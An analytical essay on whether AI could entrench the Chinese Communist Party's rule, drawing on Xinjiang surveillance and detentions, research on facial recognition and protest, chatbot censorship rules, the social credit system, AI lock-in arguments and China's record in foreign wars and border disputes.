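Two other kinds of evidence suggest that the number of detainees was very large, and a million is a reasonable estimate. Experts calculated in 2021 that the detention buildings added since 2016 could hold at least a million people, even at the state's own standard for minimum living space. In a secret speech in June 2018, which was among the hacked files, the minister of public security, Zhao Kezhi, complained four times that Xinjiang had more detainees than it had room for. Zhao also said that two million people had been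 influenced by separatist or pan-Turkic thinking, and more than two million in southern Xinjiang by religious extremism. He did not say that the state had detained all of them.

The UN's human rights office asked Beijing for official data in 2021 and received no formal response. OHCHR (2022) relied instead on Chinese laws and statistics, leaked documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been prisoners or staff in Xinjiang's facilities. It could not confirm the total number of people held, but concluded that the camps held a substantial proportion of the region's Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities between 2017 and 2019.

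None of the former detainees had been free to leave or had seen a lawyer. OHCHR found their allegations of torture and sexual violence credible. It concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

### Beijing's explanation

Beijing says it was fighting terrorism. There had been real violence, including deadly riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009, the bombing of a market there in 2014, and attacks in other Chinese cities that killed scores of people. Some Uyghurs had joined armed groups in Syria and Afghanistan. The government said in 2019 that since 2014 it had broken up 1,588 violent gangs, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices. It reports no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since 2016.

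According to this account, the camps were schools that taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people who had committed minor offences or had come under extremist influence. In December 2019, a senior official announced that all the trainees had graduated.

Any government would have acted against the bombings, and the campaign may well have prevented some. But Beijing's own figures make it hard to believe that terrorism explains the detentions. Beijing counted fewer than 13,000 terrorists in the whole region over about five years, while a single county was holding 23,000 people at once. According to the hacked files, police detained a 32-year-old woman in July 2017 because of "unusual nightly activities" and because her phone was "frequently turned off".

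The authorities began sending people to the camps in large numbers in April 2017 but did not write the camps into regional law until October 2018.

In his speech, Zhao credited Xi with personally ordering more staff, space and money for Xinjiang's detention facilities. This is good evidence that the national leadership, not just local officials, knew roughly what was happening and wanted it to continue.

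### Xinjiang after the camps

The state moved many people from camps to prisons. In 2016 Xinjiang's courts sentenced 8,136 people to more than five years in prison, life imprisonment or death. In 2017 they sentenced 86,655, more than ten times as many. Someone who began a ten-year term that year would still be in prison at the end of 2026.

OHCHR could not verify that the camps had closed, and noted that the laws behind them were still in force. Zenz writes in ChinaFile, however, that by 2022 less noticeable surveillance had largely replaced the heavy police presence and constant checks on the streets. In 2018 Chen had predicted a more "invisible" security state, with no fewer police but fewer of them in view.

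Beijing replaced Chen at the end of 2021 with Ma Xingrui, a former aerospace scientist who focused on economic growth. Chen Xiaojiang replaced Ma in July 2025. Xi visited Urumqi that September to celebrate the region's 70th anniversary and praised its stability. In January 2026, a group of independent UN experts said they were still receiving reports of forced labour among Uyghurs and other minorities. The number of people still in prison is unknown because independent investigators cannot work freely in the region.

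### What did the software add?

Mass detention does not require AI. In February 1944, Stalin's security forces used soldiers, trains and paper lists to deport about half a million Chechens and Ingush from their homeland in roughly a week. They deported everyone, so they did not need to identify suspects.

In Xinjiang the authorities wanted to sort people. Under Mao, the state controlled movement by tying everybody to the place where they were registered, but a modern economy needs workers who can travel. Human Rights Watch argues that the platform let the authorities bring back Mao's degree of control, but with restrictions that varied from person to person. Some people went to prison or a camp, some could not leave their district, and others could carry on working.

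Even this sorting took a great deal of labour. In 2014 the government sent 200,000 officials to visit people in their homes, and in December 2017 it sent more than a million to stay with mostly rural families for a week. Under a later version of the programme, officials returned for at least five days every two months. They ate with the families, asked questions and entered the answers into apps. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were red.

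Other parts of the campaign relied even more on people. Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half between 2017 and 2019, from 15.88 to 8.14 per thousand, as officials enforced birth limits more strictly. The app flagged families with more children than allowed, but local officials and clinics had enforced such limits for decades without it.

The software probably became more important once the mass arrests were over. A government can run camps with guards and fences, but watching millions of people who have gone home is much easier with cameras and databases. If this is right, AI is more useful for keeping a population quiet than for subduing it. That would be stronger evidence for the forecast of permanent rule than the size of the camps is.

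### Does facial recognition prevent protests?

Xinjiang is a poor place to measure what AI adds, because the cameras, the camps and the visiting officials all arrived within a few years of each other. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate the effect of facial recognition across China. They took 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They matched these with 28,023 purchases by police and other security bodies from companies that make facial-recognition AI, which they found in a Ministry of Finance record of almost three million government contracts. They compared China's prefectures, the administrative units between a county and a province, in each quarter.

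When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest and jumped just after it, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest.

Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the police purchases, such as a boom that brought in tax revenue and also angered people who lost their land. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that was partly due to the weather. Weather can affect whether people protest, but it has no obvious effect on whether the police sign a software contract months later. This method gave a larger estimated effect, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

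Local weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so the method had to combine it with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China on the same day.

Finding out whether the purchases reduce protest is harder. The police buy most where they have most trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The economists asked instead whether weather that favours unrest has less effect in places where the police already own more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

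unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather)

If c is negative, AI weakens the effect of the weather. The economists estimated b at about 0.92 and c at about −0.23. So in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by at least half.

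Cameras without AI made no difference, and neither did AI purchases by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or more competent local governments. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the recruits went to desk jobs. The software seems to have replaced some officers on patrol.

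This is the best statistical evidence that AI helps the Party prevent protest, and it comes from the whole country, where most people are Han. But the estimate is imprecise. In the simplest version, it is statistically significant only by a loose standard, though it is more significant in some versions that account for more local differences.

The unrest data also come from news reports. If police with better technology kept more protests out of the news, some of the apparent decline would be a decline in reporting. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities do not usually censor news of local unrest, and that the study found similar results for more and less sensitive events. Protests that depend on the weather are also presumably not very determined, and discouraging some of them falls far short of making revolt impossible. The economists say they do not think China's stability is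 mainly due to AI.

They also found that companies that won police contracts after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half. Many of the new products were for commercial customers, and the companies also became more likely to export. A government that buys AI to control its citizens may therefore also get a stronger AI industry, at least in facial recognition.

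### Chatbots and automated censors

All these systems are older than ChatGPT. In 2017, officials had to enter much of the Xinjiang police's information by hand, and the platform applied simple rules to it. A language model can read millions of private messages and summarise the ones that criticise the government, including those that contain no forbidden words. Most of the evidence that the Party uses language models for control is about censorship, with less about policing and propaganda.

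Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that could incite people to subvert the state. A technical standard from 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in November 2025, explains how a company should test for this. The company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. To comply, a chatbot therefore has to discuss some political subjects in terms that the Party accepts, rather than refuse to discuss politics at all.

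When users asked DeepSeek's chatbot about the Tiananmen Square massacre in early 2025, it either refused to answer or began an answer that then disappeared from the screen. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Developers abroad can retrain an open model to remove much of this, as Perplexity did. Most Chinese users don't have that option, because they use the official apps and the government blocks the main foreign ones.

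Language models can also censor what people write. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a database, left unprotected online, of 133,000 examples of text for a system that used a language model to find sensitive material. One example used a Chinese saying, "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", to suggest that power does not last. A filter that looks for banned words would probably miss it. TechCrunch could not establish who had built the system, but the data gave its purpose as "public opinion work", a term that usually refers to government censorship and propaganda.

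Evidence about the police is patchier, and much of it comes from an American company. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a ChatGPT user with apparent links to the Chinese government. The user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI had no evidence that the system was working. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research organisation that often criticises Beijing, reported in December 2025 that China was developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor what people say in those languages.

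In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had developed AI for tailoring propaganda to individuals and had apparently used it in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Such documents show what a company offers its customers, but give little evidence of whether the propaganda changes anyone's mind. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user, whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had ChatGPT edit reports on covert campaigns against the Party's critics. The reports described hundreds of human operators and thousands of fake accounts, so at least some of the Party's online operations still needed a large staff.

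### The social credit score that does not exist

China has no national system that gives each citizen a single score. Many people outside the country believe that it does, and that AI raises or lowers the score according to what citizens buy, whom they meet and what they say online.

The confusion began with a 2014 government plan for a "social credit system". The plan covered financial credit, the enforcement of court judgments, and the regulation of companies, and companies have been the main target ever since. In practice the system is a loose collection of databases and blacklists that different agencies run under different rules. A few cities experimented with points for individuals, mostly offering small rewards. Rongcheng, on the east coast, gave each resident 1,000 points and adjusted the total for things like volunteering and traffic offences. Sesame Credit, which foreign journalists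 often confused with the government's system, was a private scheme run by the company behind the payment app Alipay.

The blacklists can do real harm. The best known lists people who have not obeyed a court judgment, usually because they haven't paid a debt. Courts can stop them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy a plane ticket. A court could also use the list against a journalist who lost a libel case. But such a list has little to do with AI, since a clerk can run it with an ordinary database. The Party controls dissidents mainly through the police, the censors and pressure on their employers and families, none of which requires a score.

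### Would the Party treat all of China like Xinjiang?

Much of the system in Xinjiang came from elsewhere in China. Chen brought the small police stations on street corners from Tibet. In 2004, Beijing had tested dividing neighbourhoods into grids for closer monitoring. Human Rights Watch says the basic designs of Xinjiang's systems resemble those police are building across the country, although no other region has collected DNA from its whole population on such a scale.

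The Party has also used these methods on people who do not belong to a minority. In 1999 it banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement whose followers were mostly Han, and sent many thousands of them to labour camps. In June 2022, some customers of several rural banks that had frozen their savings planned to protest. Officials in the city of Zhengzhou misused the phone app that controlled movement during the Covid pandemic, turning the health codes of 1,317 customers red so that they could not travel freely. The app made it easy to stop a protest over an ordinary financial complaint, but the authorities punished five officials after a national outcry.

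Yet the Party has not treated Shanghai as it treated Kashgar. It sees a strong Uyghur identity as a step towards separatism, but encourages Han identity. It also depends on Han people to run the economy, the army and the Party itself.

Staffing is another obstacle. Beijing says about 1.1 million officials took part in the home visits in Xinjiang, roughly one for every 12 of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims. At that rate, covering all 1.4 billion people in China would take almost 120 million officials, more than the Party's entire membership. Software that could do the officials' work would remove this obstacle, but it would not give the Party a reason to detain a tenth of the adults in Shanghai. Most Chinese people would more likely face the quieter system that followed the camps, which closely monitors everybody and imprisons the few who organise. Whether the Party would relax even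 these controls once it felt safe is a separate question.

Xinjiang is much weaker evidence of how the Party would treat foreigners. The Party cannot search phones or send officials to live in people's homes in Brazil or Indonesia. It acted in Xinjiang because it feared losing control of territory it rules, and it has not tried to suppress Islam in other countries. Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and other mostly Muslim countries even signed a letter to the UN in 2019 that praised China's record in Xinjiang.

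The campaign shows how far the leadership will go against people it considers a threat when no court, newspaper or election can stop it. That should worry the people of Taiwan, whom the Party also claims to rule. The campaign already affects Uyghurs who have left China. Two-thirds of the people OHCHR interviewed said they had experienced intimidation or reprisals, often threatening calls or messages. Some said the authorities had punished their relatives in Xinjiang because the interviewees had spoken out abroad.

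## Would a Party that could not be overthrown repress more or less?

A Party that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to punish its critics, but also less reason to give way to them or to spend money on keeping everyone else content. No government has ever been in that position, so the historical evidence is only indirect. It supports the prediction of fewer concessions and less spending better than the prediction of less punishment.

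### Soldiers who can refuse

Dictators depend on people who can refuse orders, leak documents or change sides. Amodei writes that this limits how repressive an autocracy can be, because people are often unwilling to be as inhumane as their orders require.

Xu Qinxian, the general who refused to lead his army into Beijing in 1989, explained his refusal at his trial the following year. According to the transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), his superiors wanted him to provide 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. He told them that a mass political movement needed a political solution, and that soldiers could not carry out such a task when good and bad people were mixed together. He said that they had appointed him and could dismiss him. He still telephoned the order to the political commissar of his unit, the 38th Group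 Army, which went into Beijing without him. He told the court he had thought the unit should obey even though he would not take part.

A single refusal to shoot rarely stops a crackdown, but rulers fall when refusals spread. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day. Protesters often try to encourage refusals by making soldiers face a peaceful crowd. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) warns that digital surveillance and censorship give protesters fewer opportunities to do this. If the police detain the organisers beforehand, no crowd forms and soldiers never have to decide whether to shoot.

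The robot soldiers that Aschenbrenner expects would remove the decision. Software can also replace the informers and clerks who tell a government whom to arrest. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, says in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that before AI, governments struggled to recruit, train and monitor enough people for surveillance. She adds that those people had their own interests. An official might spare a friend or hide bad news to protect his career.

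The Party would still depend on some people, including the engineers who maintained the system and the commanders with authority to instruct it. It could watch a few thousand engineers far more closely than it could watch the million officials it sent into Xinjiang's homes. But an engineer who changed sides might disable the whole system or hand it to a rival, which would do more damage than a colonel defecting with his regiment.

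### Does AI tell a dictator what people think?

Fear makes people hide their opinions, including from the government. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes how censorship helps a dictator stop unhappy citizens from organising but makes it harder to find out how unhappy they are. When many people are secretly angry, a small protest can show them that their neighbours are angry too, and the government may collapse before it understands what is happening. Some dictatorships therefore run opinion polls that only officials may read.

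The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, tested whether AI solves the problem. He scored ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese social media company uses to detect politically sensitive text. Such a model learns from examples, and frightened people write few sensitive posts. Yang found that the model became less accurate as censorship and repression increased, and that it did worst in political crises, when people started to say things they had previously kept to themselves.

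Giving the censorship model more Weibo posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. Conversations in the free world can therefore improve Chinese censorship. Farrell notes that this has limits, because Chinese speakers abroad don't talk about the same things in the same way as people in China would if they were free.

Yang, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, says that new algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. This may underestimate the censors. Developers train large language models on text from all over the internet, including uncensored Chinese writing from Taiwan and elsewhere, so the training data contains plenty of dissent even if Weibo's users have not written any. Censors also may not need to understand every post. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works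 in China*, found a notable gap between the decisions of automated and human censors, but concluded that the automated system's main strength was profiling users on a large scale.

A government can recognise a forbidden opinion more easily than it can find out how many people hold it, or whether a policy is working. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make dictators worse at judging public opinion and their own policies. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When Covid appeared in Wuhan, local officials avoided using the system, punished a doctor who had warned his colleagues and kept reporting "no new cases" until important political meetings were over. In Xi's campaign against rural poverty, which he had presented as a triumph of big data and AI, some officials moved villagers into city apartments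 to improve the statistics. Software trained on figures like these would give the leadership false information that looked precise, and software trained on arrest records would single out people the police already distrusted.

A more capable AI could get around some of the lying by officials. If it had read Wuhan's hospital records directly, it might have detected the outbreak whatever officials reported. It would be less useful when top leaders made the mistake. Somebody would have to build a system that told Xi his policy was failing, and that person would have the same reasons to keep quiet as officials have now.

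Farrell calls the arguments in *Spirals of Delusion* "plausibility claims" rather than findings. Even if they are right, a badly informed Party could still be strong. A reader of his article pointed out that the Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good data on what its subjects think. During the Great Leap Forward, officials reported record harvests while tens of millions of people starved, and the Party stayed in power. AI might therefore leave the Party ignorant of what people want but able to find anyone who tries to organise them.

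### False alarms and fewer hospital beds

Software that looks for future rebels will accuse innocent people. If the government sets a low threshold for calling someone risky, it punishes and angers many harmless people, but if the threshold is high, it misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

Even accurate software could flag mostly harmless people, because real opponents are rare. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a threat to the Party, and that the software classifies 99 percent of people correctly. In a population of 1.4 billion, it would find 138,600 of the 140,000 threats. It would also flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 14 million people, so about 99 of every 100 people flagged would be no threat.

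Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. But the result depends heavily on the software's accuracy. If it were wrong about only one person in 10,000, the list would contain about 140,000 harmless people, roughly one for each real threat. An AI could also recheck the 14 million names by reading years of each person's messages, which no police force has enough staff to do. It would still have trouble identifying people who had not yet decided to protest or who had learned to behave like everyone else.

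The government could also accept the mistakes. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford political scientist, says in the same interview as Roberts that Chinese officials tolerate many false positives to avoid missing anyone. Better software might therefore spare many harmless people even if the Party became no more lenient. Roberts adds that sparing them could strengthen the surveillance system, since fewer people would have reason to resent it.

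Evidence from earlier surveillance technology is less encouraging. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2020) argues that dictators can prevent an uprising by arresting the radicals who would lead it or by buying off the moderates who might follow, usually with public services. A dictator who can't tell who the radicals are has to rely more on services. Once surveillance identifies them, arresting them becomes more efficient than buying off moderates.

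China introduced its surveillance systems in stages, so Xu could compare counties that had them with counties that did not yet have them. Between 2006 and 2017, the average county had 0.13 recorded political prisoners a year. Counties in a street-camera pilot programme had about 0.1 more than the others, so arrests almost doubled. An earlier phase, which mostly built population databases and systems for tracking identity cards, raised local spending on public security by between 4 and 12 percent. Welfare spending grew more slowly in places that had completed this phase, and counties in the later camera programme had about 2 percent fewer hospital beds than they otherwise would have.

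The number of prisoners is small, and by 2017 the gap between the two groups of counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police might have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. His study also predates language models. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a more secure Party would be more generous. If some of China's public spending is meant to prevent unrest, a Party that could prevent unrest with software would have less reason to spend that money.

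### The case for loosening

The hopeful argument is that governments rule harshly because they are afraid, so a Party that could not be overthrown would repress less. A critical article is dangerous to the Party today because it might help people discover that they agree with one another and then act. If AI made revolt impossible and everybody knew it, the same article would be harmless. Small drones could disable anyone who attacked a government building, so the police would not need to arrest people in advance for what they thought. The Party might then forbid little more than violent rebellion.

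A Party that could not be overthrown would also have a reason to allow criticism. It could learn which policies people hated without any danger that they would organise against it, and so escape the dilemma that Farrell describes.

However, dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control, even when firmly entrenched. Free speech is also worth less when it can't change anything. Villagers might be allowed to publish proof that a factory was poisoning their river, but the Party could still leave the factory open. Even so, people would be much better off if they could worship, joke and argue without fear of prison.

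The hopeful argument is weakest in assuming that the Party represses people only to prevent revolt. In 2021 the government limited children to three hours of online games a week and told broadcasters not to show men it considered effeminate, though neither group threatened its rule. In Xinjiang, it feared separatism but also wanted to change how Uyghurs thought of themselves and their religion. A Party that could not be overthrown could still want to change how people think and behave, and AI would make this easier.

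The leader would also have to feel safe from his colleagues. Citizens who could not rebel might still help one member of the Politburo embarrass another, so a leader would have reason to censor complaints about his own record. Xi does not seem to regard control of the public as enough. Brookings' *Why is Xi Jinping purging leaders of his own party?* (2026) describes the current level of purges as unprecedented since Mao. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that the purges left only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission filled after the Party expelled 33 people on 29 October.

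Repression can also make it more dangerous for a ruler to ease up later. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator whose crackdown reduces the immediate threat to him but gives him more to lose if he falls. He then chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, makes worse decisions and has reason to repress again. If he had no chance of falling, how much he had to lose would not matter. But AI would probably make the Party safer gradually, and by this logic the years before it felt completely safe could be especially harsh.

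### What Chinese history can test

Since Xi came to power in late 2012, the state has become much stronger and life in China less free. The economy grew by about 70 percent in dollar terms between 2012 and 2020. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, reports that over the same period the Party used more surveillance and controlled civil society, the media and the internet more tightly than under the two previous leaders. In July 2015 police questioned or detained about 300 human rights lawyers and activists, few of whom could have threatened a government with two million soldiers.

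This is good evidence against the idea that a stronger Party automatically represses less. It is weaker evidence about a Party that cannot fall, because the leadership did not feel secure in 2012. The Arab Spring had just brought down several dictators, and the Party was dealing with a scandal involving Bo Xilai, an ambitious member of the Politburo. Xi's arrival also makes it hard to separate the effect of growing power from that of a new leader.

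Mao tried something closer to the hopeful scenario in 1956 and 1957, when he invited intellectuals to criticise the Party in the Hundred Flowers campaign. By then the Party had defeated its armed opponents and taken over most private business. Some of the intellectuals questioned its right to rule alone. Within weeks the leadership turned on them, and it went on to label about 550,000 people "rightists". Many lost their jobs or were sent to labour camps. Mao may still have feared revolt, since Hungarians had risen against their communist government only months before. But his reaction suggests that criticism can offend rulers even when they are in firm control.

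The Party loosened its control most after Mao died in 1976. The country was poor and the Cultural Revolution had damaged the Party's reputation, so the new leaders needed people's work and approval. They let farmers sell crops, reopened universities and stopped interfering in much of private life. A Party with a decisive AI advantage would need its people's work and approval less, particularly if machines did most of the work.

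The protests of November 2022 also suggest that the Party gives ground under pressure. For almost three years, it had enforced a "zero-Covid" policy, shutting people in their homes and using phone apps to control their movements. In October, a protester hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacking the lockdowns and calling Xi a dictator. In late November, after a fire killed ten people in a locked-down part of Urumqi, crowds gathered in several cities. Many people held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without words that could be censored. On 7 December, the government announced its biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began.

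The protests probably made the zero-COVID policy end faster and in a less orderly way, but they may not have caused it to end. The government had already shortened quarantines on 11 November, Omicron was spreading despite the lockdowns, and local governments were running out of money to enforce them. The authorities afterwards detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests, so the Party changed its health policy without becoming more tolerant of dissent.

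China's surveillance tracked almost everyone's movements but did not prevent these protests. Pan explains that the lockdowns had made daily life worse for much of the population. She doubts that surveillance would provoke a similar reaction if it harmed only a few people and most others associated it with less street crime. AI could also make the next unpopular policy easier to sustain by reducing the number of guards and officials that local governments had to pay.

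If the blank-paper protests against lockdown did influence the Party, they did so because it could not be certain that they would stay small. A Party that was certain of this might let people protest, even with written slogans, and continue the lockdown anyway.

### Could AI preserve a regime after its leader died?

A repressive government does less harm if it eventually ends or changes. Mao's death on 9 September 1976 allowed China's government to change course. Less than a month later, his successors arrested his widow and three of her allies, who wanted to continue his policies. By the end of 1978, Deng Xiaoping was leading China towards markets and foreign trade.

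Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI could give a ruler a way to do so. They combine several steps:

- An AI could store a far more detailed account of the ruler's goals than any constitution. It could then work out what he would have wanted in situations that he never foresaw.
- Human values drift as one generation replaces another. A digital system can be copied exactly, and its operators can keep backups in many places to detect and correct any change.
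- AI systems loyal to these goals could replace the people who might otherwise stage a coup.
- If no foreign power could defeat the regime either, it might last for millions of years or longer.

If such a system had controlled the army, Deng could not have reversed Mao's policies, however many people agreed with him. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that this kind of lock-in would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. They also assume that developers can make advanced AI reliably pursue its assigned goals. If the Party's engineers failed at this, the system might preserve something no Party leader wanted.

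The Party would also have to agree on what to preserve. Its leaders have called both Mao's communes and Deng's markets socialism, and this vagueness has helped them change course without admitting it. Writing precise instructions for a permanent government would force them to settle their disagreements, and the losers would have strong reasons to resist before the system was running because they would know they had lost for good. Xi is 73 and has not named a successor, so a struggle over who controls the most powerful AI could coincide with a struggle over who replaces him, and AI could make the result permanent.

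Even if a leader won, he could bind his successors only by making the system's instructions impossible to change, which would mean giving up his own power to correct them. As long as he could change them, so could anyone who took over his office or stole his access. Dictators do not usually like giving up power, so many would probably keep control until they died and leave the next leader free to choose again.

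With AI protecting whoever was in charge, nobody outside the leadership could remove the Party. Its policies could still change when the leader did. A new leader might loosen them as Deng did or tighten them like Mao, and Chinese citizens would have no way to influence which kind of leader they got.

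## Does China's record abroad predict restraint once it could not be resisted?

The writer Arjun Panickssery argues in *China Derangement Syndrome* that there is no basis for expecting the Party to take over foreign governments, because it has shown so little interest in doing so. By his account, China has never attacked a country it does not border or covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government. It has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. It spends a smaller share of its income on its armed forces than France does, has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and has compromised on almost all its land borders. He adds that Britain, America and the Soviet Union all intervened overseas to spread their beliefs, while China, in Henry Kissinger's words, "does not proselytize".

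His figures mostly hold up. His claims about history do less well.

### Budgets, bases and missionaries

SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks arms spending, estimates that China spent 1.7 percent of its GDP on its armed forces in 2025, compared with 2.0 percent in France and 3.1 percent in the United States. Panickssery gives 1.7, 2.1 and 3.4 percent. China's share has hardly changed in ten years, but its economy has grown, so its military spending rose 62 percent after inflation between 2016 and 2025. That spending has risen for 31 years in a row, the longest run SIPRI has recorded for any country.

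The share of GDP that a government spends on its military reflects its priorities, but what its army can do to its neighbours depends on total spending. China spends $336 billion, about 18 times as much as Taiwan and more than five times as much as Japan. Russia, which is fighting a war of conquest, spends 7.5 percent of its GDP. China does not seem to be preparing for such a war on a world scale. If AI made conquest cheap, though, China's small share would be much less reassuring.

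The count of one foreign base is out of date. A Chinese-built naval facility at Ream, in Cambodia, is now operational, according to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025), a summary of the Pentagon's annual report to Congress. Cambodia, whose constitution forbids foreign bases, denies that Ream is one. The Pentagon also thinks China is planning more sites and has probably considered Pakistan and Angola (Daily Excelsior, *Pentagon report highlights cooperation between China and Pakistan in defence, space*, 2025). Even with all of these, China would have only a handful of foreign bases, while Panickssery counts more than 700 American ones.

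He is still right about the treaty, since China and Russia remain unwilling to promise to defend each other, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). Without bases and allies, China would find it hard to land an army in Brazil, but it doesn't need them to hack other countries. The same report describes a Chinese hacking campaign, Volt Typhoon, that got inside critical infrastructure in the United States, where it could disrupt American forces during a war.

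In one comparison, Panickssery wrongly puts American foreign aid at 1.2 percent of GDP. Before the cuts of 2025, aid was roughly 1.2 percent of the federal budget and about a quarter of 1 percent of national income. The error hardly matters to his argument, since aid is a poor guide to whether a government would coerce others.

The claim about missionaries matters more, but it is wrong about China under Mao. In the 1960s and 1970s China trained and armed communist guerrillas in South-East Asia and Africa trying to overthrow their governments. It gave the Communist Party of Burma weapons, advisers and volunteers, and let Malayan rebels run a radio station from Hunan. Deng wound down most of this support from the late 1970s because he wanted trade with the governments the rebels were fighting.

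Kissinger's description has been about right for more than 40 years. The Party stopped exporting revolution while it was getting richer and stronger. People who expect power to bring out the Party's ambitions would have predicted the opposite. But the Party had a missionary ideology within living memory, and it changed course because a new leader wanted to.

### Fighting the neighbours

The People's Republic fought several wars in its first 30 years. In 1950 and 1951 its army took control of Tibet, which had run its own affairs for almost 40 years. In October 1950 China entered Korea to fight the American-led United Nations forces that were approaching its border. It defeated India in a month-long war in 1962, fought Soviet troops over a river island in 1969, and invaded Vietnam in 1979, after Vietnam had overthrown a Chinese ally in Cambodia.

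All this fighting took place in or beside countries that border China, so none of it counts against China in Panickssery's test. The test is too easy to pass. Tsarist Russia would have passed it for most of the centuries in which it spread from Moscow to the Pacific and the edge of Afghanistan, because each conquest gave it new neighbours to conquer. The test also measures intentions poorly when a country has no means of attacking anyone farther away, and China did not commission its first aircraft carrier until 2012.

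China fails the test anyway. In January 1974 it seized the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam, which lay hundreds of kilometres from the nearest Chinese border. (If China's "entire history" includes its emperors, a Ming fleet also fought in Sri Lanka in about 1411 and carried off a king.)

The territory China kept after its wars is more informative than where it fought. Its last troops left North Korea in 1958, although it could probably have insisted on a permanent garrison. In 1962 it withdrew from the land it had overrun in north-eastern India, even though it claimed it. It left Vietnam after about a month, having suffered heavy losses. It kept Tibet, the Aksai Chin plateau on the Indian border and the Paracel Islands, all of which it had claimed before the fighting began.

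China's record abroad fits a government that wants to control the places it considers Chinese, not one that takes whatever it can. That is no reassurance to people in those places, because Tibetans did not get a vote on whether Tibet was part of China, and Taiwan's voters would not get one either.

### How China settled its borders

The most careful study of that list is *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), by the MIT political scientist M. Taylor Fravel. It examined all 23 of China's territorial disputes since 1949. China offered substantial compromises in 17 of them, and 15 of those ended in a final settlement. Hong Kong and Macao were settled too, but in those cases Britain and Portugal gave way.

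Whether China compromised in a territorial dispute depended on the kind of territory. It offered a compromise at least once in each of its 16 land frontier disputes. It never offered one over Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. Fravel calls these homeland disputes because the people there are mostly Han and the Party sees recovering the territories as part of its claim to rule. China compromised in one of four disputes over offshore islands, when Mao gave a small island to North Vietnam in 1957 to help the North against the United States.

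China's neighbours had feared much worse. In the 19th century, foreign powers made the Qing dynasty sign away almost two million square kilometres in what the Chinese call the unequal treaties. Except in Hong Kong and Macao, the People's Republic accepted the general boundaries in those treaties and argued about the details. Mao once said that China had yet to settle its account with Russia for the lost land. He soon explained that he was only "firing empty cannons", but the remark helped to prevent a nearly finished agreement with Moscow.

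Fravel noticed that China's offers came in bursts, and that each burst followed trouble at home.

| Trouble at home | China's share of the disputed land |
|---|---|
| Revolt in Tibet, 1959 | Burma 18%, Nepal 6%; India rejected an offer that would have left China 26% |
| Famine after the Great Leap Forward and unrest in Xinjiang, 1962 | North Korea 40% (of a crater lake), Mongolia 29%, Pakistan 60%, Afghanistan 0% |
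| Tiananmen protests, 1989 | Soviet Union 52% (of islands in border rivers), Laos 50%, Vietnam 50% |
| Separatist violence in Xinjiang, 1990s | Kazakhstan 22%, Kyrgyzstan 32%, Tajikistan 4% (of the Pamir mountains) |

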